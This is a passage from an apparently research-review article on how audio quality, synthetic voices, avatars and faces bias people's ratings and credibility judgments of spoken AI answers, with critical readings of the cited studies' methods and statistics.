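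The effect on rated intelligence was about half as large, at 0.20. The job in this experiment was senior sales manager, and an employer might reasonably hold a bad microphone against an applicant who will spend much of the day on calls. Treating the microphone as evidence of intelligence is harder to defend. Part of the effect on hirability may therefore be reasonable judgment, so the intelligence figure is probably a better guide to how far poor sound distorts ratings of ability. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, also told Scientific American that real hiring decisions carry higher stakes and weigh many more factors.

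One small attempt to repeat the finding failed. In *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, a one-person project from Stanford University, Barnstone (2025) played the original job recordings to 248 people and analysed the ratings of 217. Clear recordings scored 68.4 out of 100 for hirability and tinny ones 66.5, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Intelligence ratings differed by about one point.

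This result weakens the original finding without overturning it. Barnstone estimated the effect on hirability as a *d* of 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.41. That interval includes both zero and the original 0.35 for the human voice, and falls just short of the original 0.43 for the computerised one. The original hirability experiments had 600 and 1,200 listeners. Weighted by sample size, the three results average a *d* a little under 0.4, although published effects tend to be larger than the true ones. The replication was far too small to test the effect on intelligence ratings.

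It also found that listeners gave a human voice 74 points for hirability and a computerised voice 59 for the same script. This 15-point gap is much larger than any difference the microphone made. It comes from only one recording of each kind, and the computerised voice was older and obviously artificial, so it is weak evidence about the voices AI companies use now. But it suggests that the choice of voice can affect ratings more than audio quality does.

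### Witnesses on a bad line

A lower rating might matter more if people also gave the evidence less weight than it deserved. Bild and colleagues tested this with mock jurors, who read about a driver who had hit a child outside a school and rated the driver's guilt from 0 to 100. They then heard two witnesses, one for each side, disagree about how far the car had been from the child. One recording was clear, and the other had an echo that made the witness sound as if they were in a large room. The jurors then rated guilt again.

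Jurors trusted the witness with clear audio more (*d* = 0.55), and their guilt ratings shifted towards that witness's side. Sound quality had a modest effect on guilt ratings, explaining about 5% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The analysis included only the 118 of 205 participants who correctly stated the distance each witness had given, so these jurors gave less weight to the claim in poor sound even though they had heard both.

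Raters are in a similar position when they hear two contradictory model answers and don't know which is right. If one system has a worse audio connection, they may favor its answer less even though they fully understood it. Still, the jurors were judging human witnesses, and it is more natural to doubt a witness's reliability than a short factual statement.

Poor sound can also make listeners worse at telling what was said from what wasn't, which better judgment wouldn't fix. In another experiment, Bild and colleagues played people two recordings of children describing a visit to the doctor or the cinema, one clear and one with an echo. After each, listeners had to say which of 20 statements matched what the child had said. With clear sound, they recognised 72% of the true statements and wrongly accepted 32% of the false ones. With the echo, they recognised 66% of the true statements and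 wrongly accepted 38% of the false ones.

Volunteers in a pilot test transcribed the echoing recordings when they were free to pause, and the listeners could have done the same. Bild and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention to a child who seemed less credible. Most of the loss occurred when listeners heard the echoing recording first and did not yet know that a memory test would follow. Raters who know they will be asked about the content may therefore listen better, even when the sound is poor.

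Warning raters about the effect of recording quality does not reliably remove it. *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* describes two experiments with simulated Skype interviews, some edited to have poor picture and sound. Viewers rated candidates in the good-quality videos as more hirable, even in the experiment where the researchers explicitly warned them not to let the quality affect their judgment.

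This does not fit well with the simplest account of fluency, in which people misjudge because they don't know why listening feels hard. The warned viewers had been told exactly what to discount. The listeners to the children's testimony also noticed the echo and rated those recordings much harder to understand (2.0 out of 5, against 4.1). People may know that the sound is bad and still be unable to tell how much it affects their impression.

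### When difficulty has other effects

Difficulty can also signal that something is wrong and make people think harder. Bild and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at noticing false assumptions in questions when the font was hard to read. If poor sound worked this way, it might make raters more critical and more accurate. Bild and colleagues' own memory results suggest the opposite, but they acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand when difficulty helps or harms.

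*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) argues that fluency has more influence when its source matches what people are judging. If so, clear sound might do more to make an answer seem pleasant than to make it seem true. Sound can affect enjoyment, as in *Can a noisy venue be bad for comedy?* (2025), where listeners found the same comedian's jokes less funny with café noise in the background.

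A message that is easy to process does not always get a higher rating. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that the effect of ease depends on what people want to believe. If ease supports a belief they would rather not hold, they may rate the message lower. For example, a patient might resent bad news delivered smoothly. On this view, an evaluator cannot assume that clear sound raises every answer's rating by the same amount.

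A voice may also be hard to process because it is unfamiliar. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports five preregistered studies in which 3,684 adults rated products lower when the narrator's voice was neither clearly male nor clearly female. Lack of familiarity explained the effect best, and the researchers expect more exposure to overcome it. Ratings of answers read in a new kind of synthetic voice might likewise start low and rise as raters get used to the voice, even if the answers stay the same.

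The effect of an accent on ratings is harder to interpret, because listeners may react to the effort of understanding the speaker or to a stereotype about the speaker's group. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency on employability ratings* (2026) treats these as separate sources of bias, and finds that the effect of effort depends on what listeners believe about people with accents. Clearer audio would therefore remove only part of any penalty for an accent.

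### Smooth speech from a machine

Smooth speech is evidence that an answer is correct if the speaker is smoother when right than when wrong. Suppose a person speaks smoothly in 80% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, and half of their answers are correct. Out of 200 answers, 80 are smooth and correct, and 50 are smooth and incorrect. A smooth answer is therefore correct 62% of the time (80 out of 130), compared with 50% for all answers.

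Halting delivery is an even more useful signal. Only 20 of the 70 halting answers (29%) are correct, so a listener who hears this person falter has good reason to check the answer.

Text-to-speech software reads out finished text, so it doesn't falter when the text is wrong. If it reads all 200 answers smoothly and 100 of them are correct, the listener should still put the chance that any one is correct at 50%. No answer sounds halting enough to prompt a check. Listeners who have learned to trust people who speak smoothly will trust every answer a little too much.

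Synthetic voices sometimes mispronounce unusual names or misread formulas. These mistakes depend on how hard the text is to read aloud, and they may lower the ratings of good answers. A precise reply about a drug, for example, is likely to contain more technical terms than a vague one, so the voice has more words to mispronounce. Developers can also add pauses and "ums" to make a voice sound natural, but listeners can't learn anything about the answer from these unless the developer has tied them to the model's uncertainty.

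Wording can also be smooth or engaging, and a transcript preserves that. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was badly wrong. The researchers think conversation weakens people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition, an explanation that doesn't involve ease of listening.

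A comparison between two real voice assistants mixes the effects of phrasing and voice, since a chatty assistant may win votes through its wording as well as its sound. Giving both assistants the same voice would still leave the difference in phrasing.

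## What a visible face or avatar adds

An animated face has a fixed appearance, such as a strong jaw or grey hair, and movements such as smiles, nods and raised eyebrows. It may also create social presence, the feeling of being with someone. These features don't always occur together. A still portrait has an appearance but no movement, and a cartoon animal can create social presence without looking human. Appearance, movement and social presence might each change how people rate an answer, but the evidence for them varies a good deal in kind and quality.

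### Competence judged from a photograph

People quickly judge a stranger's ability from the face alone. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, Todorov and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of black-and-white photographs of the winner and runner-up in US Senate or House races. Participants chose the person who looked more competent, and the researchers discarded a pair if the participant recognised either face.

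The candidate who looked more competent won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races. When another 40 people saw each pair of faces for only one second, their choices still matched 67.6% of the Senate results.

Participants also rated Senate candidates on seven traits, and their ratings of competence, intelligence and leadership were correlated with one another. The average of those three ratings correlated at 0.58 with the margin of victory, but ratings of trustworthiness and likability did not predict it. An avatar that looks competent might therefore score higher on questions about ability even if raters don't find it likable.

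These correlations don't prove that faces won votes. Parties may, for example, put their most competent-looking people into races they expect to win. The study also suggests that other information weakens the effect. Perceived competence correlated at 0.83 with the pretend votes of participants who had only the photographs, compared with 0.56 for real votes. A rater who can check an answer should likewise rely less on the avatar's face than one who can't.

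The figure of about 70% also overstates how much a face sways any one person, because it pools the choices of many people. In a replication, *Cultural effects on the association between election outcomes and face-based trait inferences* (2017), 80 participants judged candidates from the United States and South Korea. On average, an individual's choices matched the American election results 54.6% of the time and the Korean results 54.15% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Pooling cancels out individual differences but keeps the preferences people share. The same would happen with preference data, so a face that shifts each vote only slightly could still clearly affect a ranking that combines thousands of votes.

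Artificial faces can carry these cues too. In *Effects of masculinity vs. femininity on competence judgement of politician faces* (2023), participants rated election winners as more competent than losers even from computerised versions of their faces, although the gap was larger for the original portraits.

Todorov and colleagues found no good evidence that people can accurately judge character from a face. Raters can't accurately judge an avatar from its face, because a designer chose the face and the same face appears with both right and wrong answers.

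### Expressive faces and liking

Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, studied how faces move in ordinary conversation. They recorded 52 people on video calls with a researcher posing as another participant. At one point the two had to divide a bonus, and the researcher first asked for 80% of it. Software measured how much and how variedly each person's face moved, and 176 other people rated clips from the calls.

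Both the researcher on the call and the people who watched the clips preferred participants with more expressive faces. A second study, of 1,315 people in unscripted calls, found the same link between expressiveness and liking.

Viewers also thought expressive people were easier to read, but their guesses about those people were no more accurate. Kavanagh and colleagues tested this by comparing viewers' guesses, such as whether someone had found a joke funny, with what that person reported. The researchers suggest that a lively face seems easier to understand because it gives viewers more information. An expressive avatar might similarly leave raters feeling that they know how sure the model is, even though its face gives them no information about that.

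Facial expressiveness seems to be only weakly linked to liking. In a follow-up, *Spontaneous facial expressivity predicts real-world social network size and richness* (2026), a model with expressiveness as a predictor explained only 0.7% of the variation in how much new acquaintances liked someone. Another study, *Facially Expressive People are More Popular in Newly Formed Groups* (2026), found that expressive people were more popular in new groups but that attractiveness, judged from still images, made no difference. Facial movement may therefore matter in some settings where attractiveness doesn't.

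In all of this work, participants moved their faces naturally, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the face from the effect of the person. Expressive participants also described themselves as more agreeable, and viewers may have been responding to their agreeableness. The studies measured how much viewers liked the participants and did not test whether viewers believed what they said.

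Researchers can change a robot's movement without changing its dialogue. In *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (2026), 100 people watched a robot perform four dialogue excerpts with different movements. In some versions, only the mouth moved. In others, the neck stayed still or moved at random. The version with full facial expressions, coordinated neck movement and reactions while listening scored highest for overall performance. This is better evidence that movement itself affects ratings, but participants were rating the robot's performance, so they were right to take its face into account.

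### The sense that someone is there

Social presence depends partly on small behaviours unrelated to the content of an answer. In *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), 18 people wearing virtual-reality headsets talked to "Alex", an animated figure in a café who played their childhood friend. A Gemini model wrote the replies, which took about two seconds to arrive. Depending on the version, Alex sat idle during the wait, said something like "hmm", made a thinking gesture such as tapping the table, or had a loading spinner overhead.

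Thinking gestures made Alex seem more lifelike and present than the spinner did. The spinner made Alex seem less human, apparently because it reminded people they were waiting for a computer.

Like the "ums" that developers add to synthetic voices, these ready-made gestures did not indicate how carefully the model had worked on a reply. The experiment does not show whether the gestures made people trust the replies more, because its questionnaires covered only waiting, immersion and the general experience. It was also too small to support firm conclusions, with 18 participants, all aged 19 to 30.

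### Political video and text

Video combines a face with a voice and moving pictures, so comparing it with text might show their combined effect. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans, using 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, participants watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or received no information.

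The researchers distinguished between whether participants believed that the events in a clip had really happened and whether they agreed with its message. For example, a participant might believe that Senator Bernie Sanders had said public colleges should be free, but not agree that they should be. In MIT News' *Is watching believing?* (2021), David Rand, one of the researchers, illustrated the difference with an advertisement for stain remover. Viewers may believe that the stain came out and still not want to buy the product.

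Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the events had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. It shifted attitudes by only 0.08 and 0.11. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer would report stronger belief than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, but would agree more with the message only 52% or 53% of the time. The largest effect of any clip on attitudes was smaller than the smallest effect of any clip on belief.

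The smaller figure is probably the better guide for model answers, because rating an answer means judging its claim, which is closer to agreeing with a message than to believing that an event took place. Film of a senator speaking is evidence that the senator spoke, but film of an avatar saying that a drug is safe is not evidence that the drug is safe.

This comparison is limited because many people already have opinions about college fees, whereas a rater may know nothing about the drug and be easier to sway. Wittenberg and colleagues also could not tell which features of video had the most influence, so even the small effect on attitudes may not have come from faces.

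### Language models with avatars

The largest recent experiment on language models with avatars found that people's choices changed but their opinion of the source did not. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a talking avatar, a typed chatbot or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, simulations of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Every version of the AI had the same facts about packaging and recycling. Before and after the conversation, participants chose one item from each of four pairs of household products. One item in each pair had less packaging.

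The fairest comparison is between the avatar of the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both followed similar neutral instructions. After adjustment for earlier choices and personal characteristics, people who talked to the avatar picked 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who talked to the chatbot, or about ten percentage points more. Yet both groups gave the AI the same average credibility score, 4.69 out of 7, and almost the same expertise score, 4.45 for the avatar and 4.49 for the chatbot.

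A developer who tested for presentation bias only by asking people how credible the avatar seemed would have missed this shift. The face may not have caused it, though, because people who had the avatar also heard a synthetic voice and spoke instead of typing, and the AI wrote its replies during each conversation, so the words varied. The effect was also narrow, since the unnamed avatar did not reliably change environmental attitudes and none of the avatars made people more willing to donate or to share climate information.

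The whale scored 5.26 for expertise, well above the unnamed woman, although both had the same facts. The whale described its Arctic home in the first person, and the researchers warn that people may have understood "expertise" differently for an animal. Still, the result suggests a character can seem more knowledgeable without having more information.

Text alone can strongly influence people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), written conversations with AI shifted political attitudes 8.2 percentage points more than conversations with ordinary people did. The AI's advantage over champion debaters disappeared when it had to write messages of human length at human speed, so much of that advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. An avatar that reads its answers aloud supplies information more slowly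 than a page of text, which might offset some of the influence its face adds.

Other studies have compared an avatar with a voice alone. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), the voice-only versions did slightly better. Ten people trained in psychology played a distressed first-year student and talked to an AI that offered support. Each tried two versions with a virtual human and two with only a voice.

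On scales from 0 to 10, the voice-only versions averaged higher than the embodied ones for trust (7.5 vs. 7.05), conversation quality (7.5 vs. 7.0) and how well the AI addressed participants' concerns (8.15 vs. 7.2).

Ten people are too few to show that the face caused these differences. A single participant who trusted both embodied versions 4.5 points less could account for the whole gap in trust. Wen and colleagues reported the averages without a statistical test. The voices may have differed too, since the generic voice-only version used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode while the embodied versions ran on a commercial virtual-human platform.

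The same problem affects *Botson* (2026), which compared a small robot with a voice-only agent that used the same language model. Participants gave the voice-only agent 4.33 for helpfulness and the robot 2.83, and said that ChatGPT's voice sounded more natural. But when asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, their average answer was exactly the neutral midpoint. They seem to have judged how reliable an agent's answers were separately from how pleasant it was to use, and raters might do the same if the question is specific enough.

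*Future You* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of a moving face. Participants talked to an AI version of themselves 30 years older. In the voice version, they saw a still portrait and heard a clone of their own voice. In the avatar version, the portrait moved as it spoke. A separate control group heard a neutral voice with a neutral still face. The avatar produced the largest gain in how vividly people imagined their future selves. Participants found the text and voice versions more realistic than the control, but the photorealistic avatar had no clear advantage over it. Each group had only 23 people, and the conversations differed, turning to the meaning of life more often in the avatar version.

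Designers also use clothing and setting to make an avatar seem credible. Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, showed 165 adults videos of a hospital avatar in a staff uniform, with the hospital's logo behind it and its words on the screen. Average trust was 3.92 out of 6 when participants imagined themselves as a patient and 4.31 when they imagined being a relative. No participant saw the same answers without the avatar, uniform or logo, so the scores can't show whether any of these increased trust.

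### Why an awkward face can lower ratings

Raters may score an avatar lower because it looks almost human. According to the "uncanny valley" idea, people like artificial characters more as they become more humanlike, until the resemblance is close but flawed and they start to seem eerie.

One explanation is that a realistic face raises expectations. Viewers expect a lifelike woman's eyebrows to move at exactly the right moment, which they don't expect of a cartoon fox. They notice if she smiles a little late or stares while describing a bereavement. Arora and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Nowak and Biocca in which people felt more social presence with less humanlike figures, perhaps because the realistic ones led people to expect behaviour that they didn't then see.

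In *Examining the Effects of Human-Likeness of Avatars on Emotion Perception*, Zhang, Faruk and colleagues (2025) copied the same recorded expressions onto different characters. The human avatar drew more negative emotions from viewers than the raccoon or shark did. The two studies had only 4 and 11 participants. The animals were also cuter, so resemblance to a human may not have been the reason.

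A mismatch between face and voice is another possible cause. In *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications* (2025), viewers found the facial expressions of one child avatar, Emory, much less realistic than those of another, Amelia. The researchers suggest that Emory's voice was more expressive than the face could match. However, the gap didn't depend on whether viewers could hear the voice, so a mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

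People who dislike an avatar's face may rate its answers lower, whether right or wrong, through a halo effect. Odd movements could also distract viewers, causing them to miss part of what the avatar says and spot fewer errors. In the peer-support study, some participants found the face distracting and one found its negative expressions distressing, while another said that a friendly face made it easier to talk. Better-made avatars might avoid these problems, so results from one generation of avatars may not hold for the next.

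### The missing test of perceived accuracy

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether changing an avatar's expression, but not its words or voice, affects how accurate people think its answer is. Researchers who build avatars usually ask raters about the animation instead. *Seamless Interaction* (2025), for example, asks raters whether a face moves believably, at the right time and in a way that suits the topic.

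*Reality Check* (2026) has most of what is needed to test whether a face biases ratings of AI answers, but its participants rated hand gestures instead. It put a still, moving, blurred or masked face on the same animated body to see whether the face changed those ratings.

Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, describe software that adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant without changing the assistant's voice or how it generates replies. Researchers can randomly assign people to see the avatar or not. But people may speak differently to a face, which would change the assistant's answers. Hamada and Gu point out that measuring the effect of the avatar alone would require playing everyone the same recorded audio. They have not yet tested how the avatar affects people.

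The evidence that faces bias ratings is weaker than the evidence for voices, and less consistent in direction. In voice studies, researchers have changed the sound of a finished recording or had speakers read the same text twice, and the clearer or more confident version usually scored higher. The most striking results for faces are correlations from elections and video calls, while most experiments with avatars changed the voice or the words along with the face. People tend to benefit from having a face that looks capable or lively, but avatars have sometimes increased an AI's influence and sometimes lowered its ratings. A developer who adds a face to a voice assistant therefore can't safely predict whether its answers will score higher or lower.

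## Whether spoken AI answers are believed more and their errors noticed less

Experiments that use a voice without a face are easier to interpret, because one group can read an answer while another hears the same words. Several teams have tested AI answers this way, and some added deliberate mistakes. Those experiments can show whether speech only makes people rate answers more generously or also makes them worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The participants were members of the public, not trained preference raters, but they judged the credibility of particular answers, much as raters do.

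### The same answer, read or heard

Gaiser and Utz (2023), in *Is Hearing Really Believing*, ran two online experiments with 399 and 398 people. They told participants the answers came from a new search tool called "Yoursearch". One group read six answers laid out like search results, and the other heard an Alexa voice read the same text. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Each answer cited a reputable source, a less reputable one or none. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was.

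Participants found the spoken answers more credible overall than the written ones. Errors and missing sources also lowered credibility less when the answers were spoken. These differences were clearest among people who cared little about the topic, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts.

A smart speaker's answers are spoken, unlike a page of search results, and they also seem like part of a conversation. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, therefore compared three formats in two experiments with 1,222 people. One group read an encyclopedia page, another watched a video of a chatbot typing its reply to a user, and a third watched a smart speaker answer aloud. The first experiment imitated Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa. In the second, some participants saw unbranded versions,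 which made no difference.

The information was the same in every format. Each participant judged some accurate answers and some with errors, including false facts and contradictions. For example, one answer recommended making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

If speech raised every credibility rating by the same amount, the gap between accurate and inaccurate answers would be the same for the smart speaker as for the encyclopedia page. Statisticians call a difference between these two gaps an interaction.

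Anderl and colleagues found that participants rated a smart speaker's spoken answers as more credible overall than an encyclopedia's. In both experiments, speech also narrowed the credibility gap between accurate and inaccurate answers.

The effects were modest. Format explained 11% of the variation in credibility in the first experiment and 3% in the second, leaving aside variation that other factors explained. The interaction explained 3% and 2%. People who heard the answers still tended to find the accurate ones more credible.

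The rating scale could explain part of the smaller gap. If accurate answers already score near the top, a voice can raise their scores only a little, but it can raise the scores of inaccurate answers more. The gap would then shrink even if speech increased people's confidence in both equally. Asking listeners to mark each answer as right or wrong, or to point out the mistake, would avoid much of this problem.

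Participants in a study by Anderl and colleagues rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy in general than chatbots and voice assistants. Yet they found the same information more credible when it appeared to come from a chatbot or voice assistant. A rater who claims to distrust voice assistants may likewise accept what one says about appendicitis.

### Adding speech to text on a screen

Raters often have a transcript while they listen. Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested a similar setup with 2,165 American adults, who asked a simulated language model 20 set questions. All participants saw the answers as text, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them. Participants rated each answer as not at all, somewhat, mostly or completely accurate.

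Adding speech raised these ratings slightly. If the analysis used the usual coding, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.2 times as high with speech as without it. For an average participant and topic, the chance of rating an answer "completely accurate" would rise from about 33% to 38%.

The effect varied by topic. On the same assumption, speech multiplied the odds by about 1.3 for health and cooking, 1.2 for travel, and 1.1 for careers and medications. People may have been more careful about medications, which they considered one of the riskiest topics to get wrong.

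These results are less certain than reported. Cohn and colleagues give a standard error of 0.004 for the effect of speech, which is implausibly small given how much participants' average ratings differed. A sample of this size should give a standard error of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 in the paper's own analysis of risk. With that figure, the overall effect is still statistically significant, at nearly three standard errors instead of the reported 23. The differences between topics are less certain than the overall effect, especially for careers.

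Speech had no detectable effect on how risky people thought wrong information from the system would be. This is unsurprising, because the harm from a wrong dose does not depend on how the answer is delivered. Speech also made no difference to whether people said they would check the answer elsewhere, or to how trustworthy they found the system overall. A general question about trust would therefore have missed the effect, as with the avatars that changed people's shopping choices.

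The experiment shows that a voice can make people rate answers more generously even when they can read the text. It did not compare correct answers with incorrect ones, so it does not show whether a voice makes people miss more errors.

### Trusting a voice or being unable to reread

Utz, in *Hearing or Reading*, gives two reasons why people might miss errors in speech. A humanlike voice makes us feel we are dealing with an intelligent being, and in conversation we usually assume people are telling the truth. Speech is also harder to process than text because it can't be reread. Utz's example is an answer that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then claimed that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. A listener has to remember the first sentence to notice that the second contradicts it.

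If listeners miss errors because they can't reread an answer, a transcript should help. But if the cause is their trust in a humanlike voice, a transcript may do little, and developers would need to make the voice less humanlike or give raters only text.

The results from Cohn and colleagues suggest that rereading is not the whole explanation, since speech raised ratings even with the text on the screen. Other evidence suggests that a conversational format can make errors harder to notice even without sound. In the second experiment by Anderl and colleagues, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when a chatbot typed them than when they read them on an encyclopedia page. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, which used only text, similarly found that people rated false health information as more credible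 in a chatbot conversation than in an article, although the two formats did not differ significantly overall.

But a humanlike manner doesn't explain everything either. In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019), 724 people chose among three products after hearing or reading a recommendation for one of them. They followed spoken recommendations more often than handwritten ones, even though the handwritten ones seemed to come from a more human source. According to Stanford's business school, the team's studies included computer-generated speech that sounded like a smart speaker.

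Anderl and colleagues also asked participants how easy the information was to understand, how much they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being (social presence), and how enjoyable they found it. The table gives the average ratings out of 7, with those from the first experiment listed first.

| | Smart speaker | Typing chatbot | Encyclopedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | 5.61 and 5.45 | 5.95 and 5.77 | 5.97 and 5.90 |
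| Social presence | 3.41 and 3.26 | 3.72 and 3.53 | 2.49 and 2.56 |
| Enjoyment | 4.60 and 4.32 | 4.96 and 4.99 | 5.24 and 4.53 |

Spoken answers were the hardest to understand and the least enjoyable, but people found them more credible than the encyclopedia page. This complicates the finding that clear recordings get higher ratings than tinny ones. In both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments, people who found the information easier to understand also found it more credible, as expected from research on fluency. The difficulty of listening should therefore have made the smart speaker less credible, but something else must have outweighed it.

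Social presence could be part of the answer, since it was higher for both the smart speaker and the chatbot than for the encyclopedia. But it can't explain why people noticed fewer errors with the smart speaker than with the chatbot in the first experiment, because social presence was at least as high for the chatbot. In the second experiment, people showed no reliable difference in how well they spotted errors with the two. The evidence that hearing an answer makes its errors harder to notice, apart from the effect of the conversational format, is therefore mixed.

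Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and conversation each make errors harder to notice. This is plausible, but they did not directly vary social presence or ease of understanding, and participants rated both only after judging all the answers. Participants watched someone else's conversation, which may have weakened any social effect.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

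- **Give some listeners a transcript.** If they miss errors because speech disappears, the transcript should restore most of their ability to find them.
- **Make text disappear too.** Researchers could show an answer one phrase at a time, at speaking pace, without letting readers go back. If rereading is what matters, these readers should miss about as many errors as listeners do.
- **Replace the natural voice with a mechanical one that is just as easy to understand.** If people miss errors because they trust a humanlike voice, they should now miss fewer.

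Rereading is especially useful for finding contradictions because both conflicting statements are on the page. It is less useful for an isolated false fact, such as the wrong number of bones in the human body, which readers will notice only if they know the right number or doubt the wrong one. If speech mainly hid contradictions, that would suggest listeners miss errors because they can't easily go back over what they heard. Anderl and colleagues used both kinds of error, but their main analysis combines them.

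### Changing the synthetic voice

Comparing one synthetic voice with another avoids the problem of rereading, because everyone listens. *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) used three male American voices. One, made by an older method that joins fragments of recorded speech, spoke at 100 words a minute with little variation in pitch. The other two, made by neural networks, spoke at 150 and 180 words a minute, and their pitch varied more than twice as much.

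Fifty people rated the voices. In a separate experiment, 101 people chose between meals that the voices described. The researchers matched the meals in each pair so that, for example, both were vegetarian. The voice affected people's choices independently of the meals on offer. Voices had more influence if people found them engaging, easy to understand and suited to talking about food. Dubiel and colleagues warn that a voice may steer people without their noticing.

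These results apply better to casual preferences than to judgments of accuracy. The researchers picked food because people usually choose it without much thought, and there was no correct choice between the two meals in a pair. The voices also differed in pace, pitch and the method that produced them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. People don't always trust a more natural voice more. Dubiel and colleagues cite an experiment with virtual agents in which people found a standard synthetic voice more trustworthy than a neural one that closely imitated a human speaker.

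In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 36 people with female Mandarin voices designed to sound authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant. Participants either shopped or asked questions, and in the question-answering task the researchers tried to get them to accept false answers. An authoritative voice raised the share who selected the target option from 22.7% to 77.3% in that task, and from 2.9% to 61.7% in the shopping task.

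Zhang and colleagues report a 2,027.6% increase for shopping, which is so large mainly because almost nobody chose the target to begin with. In percentage points, the increases were about 55 for questions and 59 for shopping. These are far larger than any effect in the experiments that compared speech with text.

The effect on raters is likely to be smaller. The study had only 36 participants, so its estimates are imprecise, and the researchers designed the voices to manipulate people, partly by emphasising a particular option. Listeners may reasonably take that emphasis as a hint that the assistant recommends the option. In ordinary rating work, a model usually gives one answer at a time in one voice, so raters don't hear one option emphasised over another.

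Friendly and emotional voices were often most effective at moderate intensity, while exaggerated urgency could make people resist. Listeners preferred an authoritative voice for questions and a more emotional one for shopping. If this difference holds more widely, a developer who tests a voice only on casual conversation may underestimate how much it affects belief in factual answers.

### Male and female voices in live calls

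The experiments comparing political video with text showed that believing an answer differs from being persuaded by an argument. The largest experiments on AI voices measured persuasion or people's responses to phone calls, and some found no overall difference between voices.

Ethan Busby and colleagues (2026) had about 4,300 American adults talk on the phone with an AI that tried to change their minds about government spending. According to Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, participants first gave their views on defence and on aid to the poor, and the researchers then assigned them one of these topics and a male- or female-sounding caller. Both kinds of caller followed the same instructions. Human actors would find this hard, because men and women may argue differently as well as sound different.

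The caller was not meaningfully more persuasive with a male or a female voice. The listener's gender and the topic mattered more. Women were generally more open to changing their minds than men, and people changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor.

With so many participants, this is good evidence against a large average effect of voice gender on these two topics. However, *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from the researchers' laboratory, reports that female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, and that male-sounding voices had no such disadvantage. Since female-sounding voices did about as well as male-sounding ones overall, either this disadvantage was small or they did slightly better when their position fitted the stereotype.

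The experiment did not test expressiveness. Male- and female-sounding voices can be equally warm, fluent and confident, so finding no difference between them does not show that a flat voice would have been as persuasive. Callers also composed their replies during each conversation, so the wording varied even though the instructions stayed the same.

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* suggests that a voice's tone may matter more than its gender. In its five field experiments, with 123,946 automated calls from a chatbot to customers, no single voice worked best for everyone. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one. The voice's apparent age had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. The customers' responses reveal little about whether they believed factual claims.

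### Conversations where speech or flattery made little difference

Tessitore and colleagues had people use ChatGPT by text or by speech on story-based tasks that required careful reasoning. The format made no significant difference to how truthful people found the system, how much they doubted its accuracy, or how useful or easy to use they found it. The only reported difference was on a question about trust in technological systems generally, which people who used speech answered more favourably (*d* = 0.59).

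This positive result is weak evidence because the questionnaire had nine items. If the answers were independent and speech had no effect at all, the chance of at least one *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would still be 37%. The reported *p*-value was 0.019, which would not be significant after a standard correction for nine tests.

The results that showed no difference are also limited, because an effect of this size with that *p*-value implies a sample of roughly 70 people at most. Cohn and colleagues found an increase in perceived accuracy equivalent to a *d* of only about 0.1, and detecting an effect that small would usually take more than a thousand people in each group. Tessitore's experiment therefore gives some evidence against a large effect on perceived truthfulness, but it is compatible with a small one like theirs.

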